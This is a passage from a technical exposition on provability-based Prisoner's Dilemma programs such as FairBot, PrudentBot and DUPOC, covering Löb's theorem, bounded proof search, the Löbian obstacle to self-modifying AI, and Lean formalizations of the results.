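The first condition is the same as FairBot's. The second tests how X treats DefectBot. If X is a FairBot, it defects against DefectBot exactly when its checker rejects every text offered as a proof that DefectBot cooperates. A consistent system that contains PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so any such text that X's checker accepted would indicate a problem with X's proof system.

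Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's generosity to CooperateBot a defect. In their example, someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect people. The virus could mutate into something much worse, though it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a virus that always cooperates, and nobody would infect their friends to return the virus's cooperation. They argue that much of the world, like the virus, can be described as a player but doesn't respond to what anyone predicts.

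A program that cooperates with FairBot can't also defect against CooperateBot if it considers only the opponent's move against it. It has to look at how the opponent treats some third program. Barasz and colleagues prove this for modal agents, whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler modal agents. Suppose a modal agent considers only the opponent's move against it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates in return. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the agent has the same evidence about both opponents and cooperates with both.

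The test runs in PA+1 because PA can't prove that an ordinary FairBot defects against DefectBot, whereas PA+1 can.

In general, PrudentBot's test of whether the other agent defects against DefectBot needs a stronger proof system than its search for a proof of cooperation. If the test and the search both used PA, PrudentBot would defect against every ordinary FairBot and against its own copies. If both used PA+1, it would cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA, but still not with a copy of itself, because the copy would search for a proof of cooperation in PA+1, and PA+1 can't prove that this search fails for DefectBot. If the search uses PA and the test uses PA+1, a copy passes the test, and Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation as it does for two FairBots.

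### PrudentBot against four FairBots

Let S be the proof system of a FairBot that plays against PrudentBot, and suppose S contains PA. Since DefectBot halts, the FairBot defects against it exactly when S is consistent. PA proves this equivalence for each of the systems below, so the FairBot passes PrudentBot's test exactly when PA+1 proves that S is consistent.

If PA+1 proves that S is consistent, PrudentBot's test succeeds, and PA can prove that it succeeds by writing out the successful search. PrudentBot then behaves like a FairBot with PA, and the base-theory argument gives mutual cooperation. If PA+1 doesn't prove that S is consistent, PrudentBot defects.

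**PA.** PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so the test succeeds and both agents cooperate. Barasz and colleagues prove only this one of the four results, and the others follow from their definition of PrudentBot.

If the FairBot uses PA+1, PrudentBot's test requires PA+1 to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA+1 can't do this unless it is inconsistent, so the test fails and PrudentBot defects. Because PA+1 is sound, it doesn't prove that PrudentBot cooperates, so the FairBot defects too.

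PA can prove, by the earlier argument, that PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent too. The test therefore succeeds, and both agents cooperate.

A FairBot that uses PA plus "0 = 1" cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 proves that this FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it doesn't also prove that the FairBot defects. PrudentBot therefore defects while the FairBot cooperates.

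In the table, PrudentBot's move comes first.

| The FairBot's system | Sound | PA+1 proves it consistent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | yes | C, C |
| PA+1 | yes | no | D, D |
| PA+¬Con(PA) | no | yes | C, C |
| PA plus "0 = 1" | no | no | D, C |

PrudentBot's test detects whether PA+1 can prove the opponent's proof system consistent. This is different from testing soundness, because both sound and unsound systems can pass or fail. For example, if a FairBot uses PA, adding the true axiom Con(PA), which turns PA into PA+1, loses PrudentBot's cooperation, while adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) keeps it.

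The same thing happens with the contradictory pair U and V from earlier. U passes despite its false axiom, "PA is not Σ1-sound", because if U were inconsistent, PA would prove its own Σ1-soundness and hence its own consistency. V, whose axiom "PA is Σ1-sound" is true, fails. It proves that PA+1 is consistent, so if PA+1 could prove V consistent, PA+1 could also prove its own consistency.

The test also covers only one false sentence. A program might defect against DefectBot and cooperate with everyone else. PA proves both facts that PrudentBot requires, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2, when defecting would have given it 3. Conversely, a FairBot's checker could work perfectly except that it accepts any text as a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot defects against this FairBot because of that flaw, even though the flaw doesn't affect their own game.

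Since PrudentBot's safety depends only on its search in PA, a wrong result on the test can't get it exploited. The error can only make PrudentBot miss a chance to get a payoff of 3 or end up in mutual defection.

### A stronger test

Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can run its test in a much higher PA+n instead of PA+1. It can then cooperate with more opponents and is just as safe.

PA+2, for example, proves that PA+1 is consistent, so if PrudentBot runs its test in PA+2, the FairBot that uses PA+1 passes. The base-theory argument then applies again, and the outcome changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A test in PA+n passes FairBots that use PA through PA+(n−1), but the inconsistent FairBot fails however large n is.

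Two PrudentBots don't need to use the same n to cooperate. A PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that the PrudentBot defects, whatever its n is. Two PrudentBots with tests in PA+1 and PA+100 therefore pass each other's tests and cooperate.

A stronger test makes PrudentBot harder to predict. With the usual test in PA+1, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because PA+1 doesn't prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues note that proving that PrudentBot defects takes PA+2, because the proof relies on the consistency of PA+1. If the test runs in PA+n, an opponent needs PA+(n+1) to prove how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that for any pair of agents in their paper, some PA+n is strong enough to prove what both do.

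No single n works for every FairBot, though. A test in PA+n rejects a FairBot that uses PA+n, because PA+n can't prove its own consistency. The same is true of any consistent test system that contains PA, so whichever one a programmer chooses, the test will reject an opponent that uses the same system, even if that system is sound.

### WaitFairBot

Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents that defeat PrudentBot for a different reason. For each number K there is one called WaitFairBot_K:

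```
WaitFairBot_K(X):
    if PA+K is consistent
       and PA+K proves "X(WaitFairBot_K) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

WaitFairBot_K is a FairBot that verifies its own proof system is consistent before it acts on a proof. It needs an oracle to do this, because no finite search can establish consistency.

This agent easily passes PrudentBot's test. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA+K were consistent and proved that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would make PA+K inconsistent, so the agent defects. PA can prove this without assuming that PA+K is consistent, so the test wouldn't even need PA+1 here.

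PrudentBot fails to find a proof in PA that WaitFairBot_K cooperates. PA can prove from WaitFairBot_K's definition that it cooperates only if PA+K is consistent. A proof in PA that it cooperates would therefore give a proof in PA that PA+K is consistent, and hence that PA is, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So PrudentBot defects. WaitFairBot_K then finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

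To cooperate with WaitFairBot_K, PrudentBot would have to search for a proof of cooperation in a stronger system. Strengthening only its test system makes no difference, since WaitFairBot_K already passes the test. If PrudentBot searches in PA+(K+1) and runs the test in PA+(K+2), it can prove that WaitFairBot_K's consistency condition holds. It can then treat WaitFairBot_K as an ordinary FairBot that uses PA+K, and the two cooperate by Löb's theorem. But the new PrudentBot fails in the same way against WaitFairBot_(K+1).

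According to Barasz and colleagues, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough for that agent. They only sketch the proof. If PA+K were inconsistent, WaitFairBot_K would defect against everyone, so a system that can't prove PA+K consistent can't prove that WaitFairBot_K ever cooperates. A modal agent's fixed definition limits the strength of the proof systems it can use, and a large enough K is beyond that limit.

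So no strength is enough for every opponent. It is unclear how much this matters, because WaitFairBots are bad at cooperating with each other. For WaitFairBot_K to cooperate with WaitFairBot_J, PA+K has to prove that PA+J is consistent, which requires K to be greater than J. For WaitFairBot_J to cooperate in return, J has to be greater than K, and both can't be true. Two WaitFairBots therefore always defect against each other, even if they are exact copies. Their extra caution about their own checkers gives them no protection that a FairBot with a sound system lacks.

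### Relying on another agent's proof

In all of these games, an agent uses facts about the opponent's checker to predict the opponent's move, without adopting the opponent's conclusions. If an agent does want to adopt them, it matters a great deal whether they are true.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes an AI that uses PA and comes across an automated theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a sentence only after finding a proof of it. The prover then displays a lemma L that would be very useful to the AI. Can the AI use L?

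The AI can prove □L, the statement that PA proves the lemma L, because it knows how the prover works. To use the lemma, it has to infer L from □L. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □L → L only if it proves L. So the AI has to prove the lemma itself, even though the prover reasons exactly as it does.

Two FairBots don't have this problem, because each one's code makes it cooperate when its checker accepts a proof. But L might be a claim about prime numbers, which no code can make true.

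The problem becomes more serious when an agent builds another agent. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the standard paper on this, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013. They call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, which can then do the same, in a repeating pattern. Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe:

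1. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule.
2. It can prove that whatever the successor does, PA will have proved that action safe.
3. To approve the successor, it has to conclude that the action *is* safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that PA already proves safe.

The agent would have to examine each of its successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think for itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

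One way for an agent to trust its successor's proofs is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Suppose the successor uses PA and the first agent uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. Suppose also that "safe" means that some disaster never happens. If PA proved this falsely, the disaster would happen at some particular step. Tracing events up to that step would give a PA proof that the disaster happens, so PA would be inconsistent. Since PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, the first agent can accept the successor's proofs that the disaster never happens.

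However, PA+1 can't accept every PA proof that a search succeeds. If it could prove "if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent", it could combine this with its axiom Con(PA) and conclude that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. This conclusion is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. Even for claims that something never happens, each generation must use a weaker system than the last, so an agent that starts with PA+3 reaches PA after three generations.

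An agent cannot simply assume that all equally strong systems are trustworthy, because its own system is one of them. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* considers a system PA*, which has the axioms of PA and, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if PA* proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA* proves every φ, so it is inconsistent. This is worse than the risk that FairBot took with RejectBot. Assuming that an opponent's checker accepts all of PA's theorems is harmless if it does, but adding the assumption that one's own system proves only truths makes the system inconsistent, even if it was trustworthy before.

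The post has a story about why this makes sense. A mathematician believes a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor told her, and she has verified that her advisor reasons just as she does. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone has checked the previous person's reasoning, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. With a sound system, something has to decrease with each step back, so that the chain ends with someone who proved the theorem. In the sequence of weaker systems, the system's strength decreases.

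The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a way to keep the strength the same. The AI may act if PA proves that the action is safe, or proves that this is provable, or proves that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. Suppose the AI can prove that lemma L implies that an action is safe:

1. PA proves L → safe, so it proves □(L → safe).
2. PA proves □L, because the AI has verified how the prover works.
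3. PA therefore proves □safe, and Weaver's rule permits the action.

If PA is sound, a proof of □safe is as reliable as an ordinary proof, because □safe is then true, which means PA proves that the action is safe. If the prover got L from another prover, the AI can only prove □□L, but from this it can derive □□safe, which the rule also permits.

The number of boxes decreases here, and a prover that displays L must display this number too. If the AI knows only that there is *some* number, it can't write down the sentence it would have to prove, and Weaver's rule doesn't help. So the AI still can't fully rely on another system that uses the same rule.

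In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) gets a basic form of tiling from a related idea. Instead of proving outright that an action is safe, his agent proves that a proof of safety will turn up later. He says the idea isn't new.

It is less clear whether the obstacle matters to agents that don't insist on proofs. One commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* doubted that the argument would hold if the theorem prover had even a tiny chance of error, as any real prover would. The post's author replied that probabilistic reasoning might remove the problem, but saw no strong reason to expect this. An AI would also probably still use ordinary logic to reason about another AI's source code.

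*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents tile, but the paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

### Checking the proof again

The theorem prover in the story shows only its conclusion. If it showed the whole proof, the AI could run its own checker on the text. If the checker accepts, the AI's own system proves L, and the AI no longer has to get from □L to L. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. The worst a broken or hostile prover could do is waste the AI's time with texts that the checker rejects.

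This also works between agents with different systems, up to a point. Suppose the AI uses PA and receives a proof in PA+1. Its checker rejects any line that uses the axiom Con(PA). But the AI can mechanically convert the proof into a PA proof of "if PA is consistent, then L". It must still decide whether to believe that PA is consistent, but it doesn't have to trust the sender for any step of the reasoning.

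Mathematicians increasingly work this way with proofs written by AI models. Duclaux and colleagues report that agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of their roughly 159,000-line Lean formalization. They don't need to trust anything the agents write, because Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks every theorem. They do have to trust other things, including an existing library for logic and the ten definitions they added to it. If a definition doesn't mean what its author intended, a valid proof can establish the wrong thing.

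The extra axioms in a received proof also need checking, since a proof can pass the kernel and still rest on an assumption that someone slipped in. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization* includes an automatic test that records which axioms each of the project's 56 declarations depends on and fails the build if that list changes.

An agent can have the same problem with its own memory. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* imagines a program that proves a theorem, saves a note that a proof exists, and then restarts. When the program reads the note, it can't tell whether the reasoning was its own, because anyone could have put the note there. If it also saved the proof, it can check the proof again, and it doesn't matter who wrote the note. Another commenter suggests that a long chain of agents could mostly trust each other's claims, as people do, as long as any of them could demand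 the proof and someone did so every few steps.

Agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma could also exchange proofs. An opponent might include with its source code a proof that it cooperates, and FairBot could check that proof before starting its own search. If FairBot's system is sound, a faulty proof can't lead it to cooperate with a defector.

The attached proof can't replace the search entirely, though. Suppose each agent only checks a text supplied by the other and never searches for a proof itself. The text given to agent 1 has to prove that agent 2 cooperates, and agent 2's move depends on the text agent 2 was given. If each proof has to quote the other in full, each has to be longer than the other, which is impossible. When the agents do search, the proof doesn't have to mention any particular text. It uses only Löb's theorem and the fact that each agent will find a proof if there is one.

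## Agents with limited proof length

A FairBot that has to answer can't search for proofs forever. It needs a length limit, k, and stops searching once it has tried every text of up to k characters. DUPOC is a FairBot of this kind.

The proof-length budget can change an agent's choice even against the simplest opponents. Critch and colleagues describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. With a budget of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a budget of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. Similarly, a DUPOC with a tiny budget defects against CooperateBot because it can't prove that CooperateBot cooperates.

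Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although they seem to face a worse problem. Each needs a proof about the other's search, which is a search for a proof about its own search, and so on. A proof that followed this regress all the way down would exceed any budget. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out of budget and both programs would defect.

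### Löb's theorem with a budget

Let □_k φ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two DUPOCs with budget k cooperate". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved the following for a proof system S:

*Suppose S proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k. If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves p(k) for all k above k̂.*

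For two copies of DUPOC, f(k) is simply k. A smaller f helps when an agent has to extend a proof before acting on it. CIMCIC, for example, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Getting from "we both cooperate" to this conditional takes a few extra lines, so Critch and colleagues use f(k) = k/2, which leaves half the budget for those lines. They conclude that if k is large enough, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, and so do a CIMCIC and a DUPOC.

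How fast f has to grow depends on two costs:

- **Writing down k.** A proof about a particular k has to mention it. In binary this takes about log k digits. PA's traditional notation writes 5 as SSSSS0, with one S for each unit, so the number k alone would use up the whole budget. The theorem therefore requires a system with a more compact notation.
- **Encoding a proof.** If φ has a proof of ℓ characters, S can also prove that it does. Let E(ℓ) be the number of characters this second proof may need. The theorem requires S to prove □_ℓ φ → □_E(ℓ) □_ℓ φ, which is condition 3 from the unbounded proof with lengths added.

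The growth requirement is that f(k) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. Critch expects E to be roughly linear for real theorem provers. In that case, any f that grows faster than log k meets the requirement, and f(k) = k meets it easily.

The proof follows the unbounded one and keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k but is small enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

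1. There is a self-referential statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k). A single proof in S establishes this for all k.
2. To get the equivalence for a particular k, S fills in the number, which adds about log k characters to the proof.
3. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Then S can prove that it does in at most E(g(k)) characters.
4. The proofs from steps 2 and 3, together with the proof of ψ(k), give a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + E(g(k)) + log k, which is less than f(k) if k is large.
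5. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows. So □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k, and this is just ψ(k).
6. Steps 1 to 5 form one proof in S that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Filling in a particular k gives a proof of about log k characters, which is less than g(k) if k is large.
7. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows by step 5.

None of the steps requires S to be sound or consistent. They involve writing proofs, combining them and adding up their lengths, all of which can be done within S.

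Getting from the theorem to the programs' moves doesn't require soundness either. S has one proof that covers every k above k̂. Filling in a particular k adds about log k characters, so for large k the resulting proof is within the length limit, both DUPOCs find it, and both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues include this step in their version of the theorem, which concludes that p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

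### The system has to know how fast f grows

S has to prove the length comparisons in steps 4 and 6. Critch assumes only that f grows fast enough, which isn't quite sufficient, because S may be unable to prove that it does. The following counterexample and the other unsourced arguments below don't come from the literature.

Let S be PA with binary numbers. Let p(k) be "no number below k codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Let f(k) be k if p(k) is true, and 0 if it isn't. If PA is consistent, f(k) is always k, so f grows fast enough. PA also proves the theorem's assumption, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), because either p(k) holds, or f(k) is 0 and □_f(k) p(k) is false, since no proof has 0 characters. By the theorem, PA would then prove that p(k) holds for all large k. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

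So S must also be able to prove that f grows fast enough. PA can easily do this for f(k) = k, so the result about two DUPOCs is unaffected. This is presumably what Levine means by the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, and he asks mathematicians to establish it for a specific system and coding.

### G-fair agents

A proof about an opponent has to describe the opponent, so a DUPOC with a fixed proof budget of k characters can't prove anything about a program whose description is longer than k characters. This can happen even between two DUPOCs. If one has budget m and the other has budget n, and n has more than m digits, the first can't fit n into a proof.

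Critch solves this by letting the budget grow with the length of the opponent's source code. Let G be an increasing function and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's source. An agent A_k is G-fair if S proves:

*If "the opponent cooperates with A_k" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, then A_k cooperates.*

By his cooperation theorem, any two kinds of G-fair agents, A and B, have a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n are both above r. The agents can have different code and different budgets. The theorem requires E(c log k) to grow more slowly than k for every constant c, and G to grow fast enough.

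G(ℓ) has to exceed 6f(2^ℓ) for some function f that grows fast enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem but more slowly than k. If E is linear, f(k) = (log₂ k)² meets both conditions, and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is then enough. Against an opponent with 1,000 characters of source code, this G adds 7 million characters to the budget.

G-fairness only contains the "if" half of FairBot's rule, so it gives no protection against defectors. Even CooperateBot is G-fair.

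The theorem also fixes one proof system for both agents, but the base-theory argument extends it to different systems as long as the proofs don't become too long. Suppose two DUPOCs use systems that only add axioms to PA, such as PA+1 and PA+¬Con(PA). Every PA proof is then a valid proof of the same length in both systems. Bounded Löb for PA with f(k) = k/2 therefore gives mutual cooperation for large k, even though the two systems contradict each other.

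If a checker needs its proofs in a different format, converting a PA proof may make it longer. The argument still works, with an f close to √k, if conversion squares the length, but it fails if the increase is exponential. In that case, a PA proof could have only about log k characters before conversion, and f(k) = log k grows too slowly for the theorem.

### The repair and the missing threshold

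Levine refers to a "repaired cooperation argument", but his statement of the problem doesn't say what the repair was. At least two steps in Critch's proof of the cooperation theorem need one:

- The proof assumes that f is increasing, but the theorem doesn't include this condition.
- Critch shows how to get from a proof about all numbers to a short proof about a particular number, but only if the first proof has a known, fixed length. The cooperation argument applies this to a proof that it merely supposes to exist, whose length depends on k.

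Both look easy to fix. One can add the condition on f and prove the second fact for proofs of any length by the same method of filling in the number. Levine may have intended something else.

A bigger gap is that none of these results establishes how large k has to be. If k is too small, two DUPOCs both defect, and nobody has worked out whether a million characters is enough. Duclaux and colleagues don't compute the threshold either. Some of their proofs use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a sentence has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. The theorem shows that a proof exists, but not how long it is.

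The "large enough" k could be very large. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for their system, the encoding cost E is at most a polynomial of degree 16. The theorem still holds because k eventually outgrows any power of log k, but k doesn't permanently overtake (log₂ k)¹⁶ until it reaches about 3 × 10³². DUPOC may not need a budget that large, because 16 is only an upper bound on the degree and E may be much lower.

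Levine poses this as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of P can be if □P → P has a proof of k characters. A programmer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to choose a proof-length budget. As a first experiment, Levine suggests running bounded proof searches for two specific agents in a weak system and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

The programs as written are impractical to run because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a more efficient search could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they leave this as an open problem too.

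### Safety within a budget

DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates with it. It is therefore safe even if its proof system proves falsehoods or is inconsistent, as long as every proof of a false sentence of the form "X cooperates with DUPOC" is longer than k characters.

Suppose DUPOC's proof system is inconsistent, but its shortest contradiction is a billion characters long. If DUPOC searches only proofs of up to a million characters, it still defects against DefectBot, because a proof that short that DefectBot cooperates, combined with the short proof that it defects, would give a contradiction far shorter than a billion characters.

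Consistency also becomes easier to prove when only proofs up to a certain length are considered. Let Con_S(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction in n characters or fewer. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S can't prove that Con_S(n) holds for all n. But it can prove Con_S(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many texts to check, so the remaining question is how long that proof has to be.

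A proof that goes through the texts one at a time takes exponentially many characters. Much shorter proofs may exist, but Duclaux and colleagues cite a lower bound, due to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, of n^ε characters for some ε greater than 0.

It might seem that DUPOC is safe if its system has no contradiction of up to k characters. That holds against DefectBot, give or take a few lines, but not against every program that halts. Take an enormous number N and let DUPOC's system be PA plus the false axiom "PA has a contradiction of at most N characters". The opponent is ContradictionBot with a time limit:

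```
LimitedContradictionBot(X):
    for each text of at most N characters:
        if it is a proof of "0 = 1" in PA:
            return C
    return D
```

DUPOC's false axiom gives a short proof that this opponent cooperates, so DUPOC cooperates and the opponent defects. The system is inconsistent, since PA can refute the axiom by checking every text of up to N characters. But a contradiction would amount to a PA proof that PA has no contradiction of up to N characters. By the lower bound, that proof gets longer as N grows, so for large enough N it far exceeds DUPOC's length limit.

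If the shortest proof that X defects has d characters, combining it with a false proof that X cooperates would give a contradiction of about k + d characters. DUPOC is safe against X if its system has no contradiction up to about that length. If X runs for a very long time before defecting, d can be much larger than k.

### Proving that a search has failed

In the matches above, the agents cooperate because they find proofs. Some programs cooperate because a search *fails*, and then their opponents need to prove that it fails. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that such a proof may not fit within the budget of the search itself:

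```
AntiBot(X):
    if some text of at most k characters proves "AntiBot(AntiBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

1. Suppose AntiBot finds a proof when it plays a copy of itself. It then returns C, so the sentence it proved is false. This can't happen if the system is sound.
2. The search therefore fails and AntiBot returns D, which makes the sentence "AntiBot(AntiBot) = D" true.
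3. If this sentence had a proof of at most k characters, the search would have found it. So every proof of it is longer than k.

Consistency would be enough in step 1, because the system could also trace AntiBot's run to prove that it returns C. The system can still prove that AntiBot returns D by checking every text up to length k.

AntiBot is a special case because it does the opposite of whatever it proves about itself. It is harder to say how long a proof must be to show that an ordinary search fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays DUPOC and both have a budget of k characters, its search fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

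DUPOC can easily prove that its code differs from CUPOD's. It is harder to prove that CupodTrollBot finds no proof that they are the same. Such a proof would give the system a contradiction of about k characters, so DUPOC essentially has to prove Con_S(k) in only k characters.

Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC finds its proof for some large k, then S proves that it has no contradiction of up to about k characters, in a proof of about k characters. These lengths differ from k by amounts on the order of log k and (log k)². As far as they know, nobody has determined whether such short consistency proofs exist. The lower bound of n^ε doesn't settle the question, and a proof of length 2n would exceed the budget.

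If DUPOC finds a proof, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects and gets 3 by exploiting CupodTrollBot, so DUPOC's owner would prefer the proof search to fail.

This problem arises only because the two budgets are similar. If DUPOC's budget were exponentially larger than CupodTrollBot's, DUPOC could find the proof that lists every text, and both would cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, including each program paired with itself. They determine the outcome of 69 pairs. The other nine all involve DUPOC or CIMCIC and depend on proofs of this kind.

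One of the nine is CUPOD against CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. They had ruled out only the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show what decides between the others:

- If CIMCIC proves that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC doesn't find that proof but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
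- If neither finds its proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

### PrudentBot with a budget

PrudentBot also needs to prove that a proof search fails, because it tests whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues run this test in PA+1, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that when all the programs share one proof system, the only counterpart to PA+1 is a larger limit on proof length.

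In the paper's bounded PrudentBot, the test and the search for a proof of cooperation have the same budget k. The paper leaves open whether this PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC, or even with a copy of itself. In these matches, both programs cooperate if k is large enough for the proofs showing that the searches fail, and otherwise both defect.

Giving PrudentBot a larger budget for its test alone would solve the problem. Suppose PrudentBot plays DUPOC, and both use the system S and have budget k for proofs of cooperation. Let PrudentBot's budget for its test be K, which is large enough for a proof that goes through every text of up to k characters.

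1. Suppose DUPOC finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. S can then prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, by listing all the texts. This proof fits within K, so the test succeeds.
2. Suppose DUPOC does find such a proof. S then has a contradiction of about k characters, from which it can prove anything, including that DUPOC defects against DefectBot. This proof also fits within K, so the test succeeds again.
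3. S can carry out steps 1 and 2 for all k at once. It therefore has a short proof that the test succeeds, without having to establish which of the two cases holds.
4. So S has a short proof that PrudentBot acts like DUPOC in this match. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, both cooperate if k is large.

The same argument works for two copies of this PrudentBot. However, K is exponentially larger than k, and the number of texts the test may have to search is exponential in K.

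A larger test budget also changes which proof systems an agent can use and still pass. Without budgets, a consistent test system always rejects a FairBot that uses the same system. With budgets, a PA test with a large enough K passes a DUPOC that uses PA, PA+1 or any other consistent system, because the DUPOC's run against DefectBot is finite and ends in D, and PA can verify it step by step. Even a DUPOC with an inconsistent system passes if its budget is too small to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

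### The Lean formalizations

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, including the statements about what the undecided matches depend on. The formalization contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and took about two months. Lean checks proofs about how the proof searches turn out rather than running the searches, which would take far too long.

About 96,000 of the formalization's 159,000 lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs with overhead polynomial in their length, which is the bounded version of condition 3. Critch and colleagues assume linear overhead. The polynomial bound is weaker, but Duclaux and colleagues prove it for a specific system. It is sufficient because the argument encodes only proofs that are very short compared to k.

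The formalization uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It counts every symbol in a proof, so a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. Programs write their budgets in binary, so mentioning k takes only about log k symbols. Critch's original proof allows abbreviations, so that a long number or formula has to be written out only once, but the formalized version doesn't need them.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, describes a smaller Lean library covering nine programs, with handwritten, machine-checked proofs of the outcomes for all 45 pairs. An automated pipeline that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into Lean theorems then re-proved 40 of those outcomes by itself.

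By working with a precise system, Duclaux and colleagues also found the mistake about DIMCID described earlier. They refute the answer that Critch and colleagues give to an exercise they mark as easy, which is that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate.

The exercise doesn't specify the proof budget k. The original answer is correct if k is very small, because DIMCID then finds no proof and cooperates by default. It is wrong once k is large enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem to apply. Critch and colleagues had themselves used that theorem to show that DIMCID defects against its own copy, and nearly the same argument shows that it defects against any opponent.

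### Eight programs under both answers

Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of their eight-program library twice to see how much the undecided matches matter. They first assumed that the proofs of failed searches don't fit within the budget, then that they do. Neither assumption is proved, so they presented the first as a convention.

The assumption affects two pairs in this library, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot. DBot runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and makes the opposite move. EBot starts with the same test and defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it tests the opponent against other programs before deciding. Both bots cooperate with DUPOC because DUPOC's proof search against DefectBot fails. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove that this search fails.

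The equilibria fall into separate groups, each with its own probability of mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also ran their population simulations under both assumptions, with 1,000 random starting mixtures each time. They set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 rather than 1, and the payoff for being exploited to −1 rather than 0.

| | The proofs don't fit | The proofs fit |
|---|---|---|
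| DUPOC against DBot or EBot | D, C | C, C |
| Groups of equilibria | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of mutual cooperation in each group | 1, 11/18, 0 | 1, 11/18, 14/27, 43/147, 0 |
| Populations that reached full cooperation | 1,000 | 959 |

The equilibria with full cooperation are the same under both assumptions, and most populations reach them either way. The other 41 populations under the second assumption were still at full defection when the simulation ended. DUPOC can invade such a population, but only very slowly. Finding the proofs lowers DUPOC's payoff against DBot and EBot from 3 to 2, because it then cooperates with them instead of exploiting them.

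## Replacing proof by simulation or by partial knowledge of the opponent

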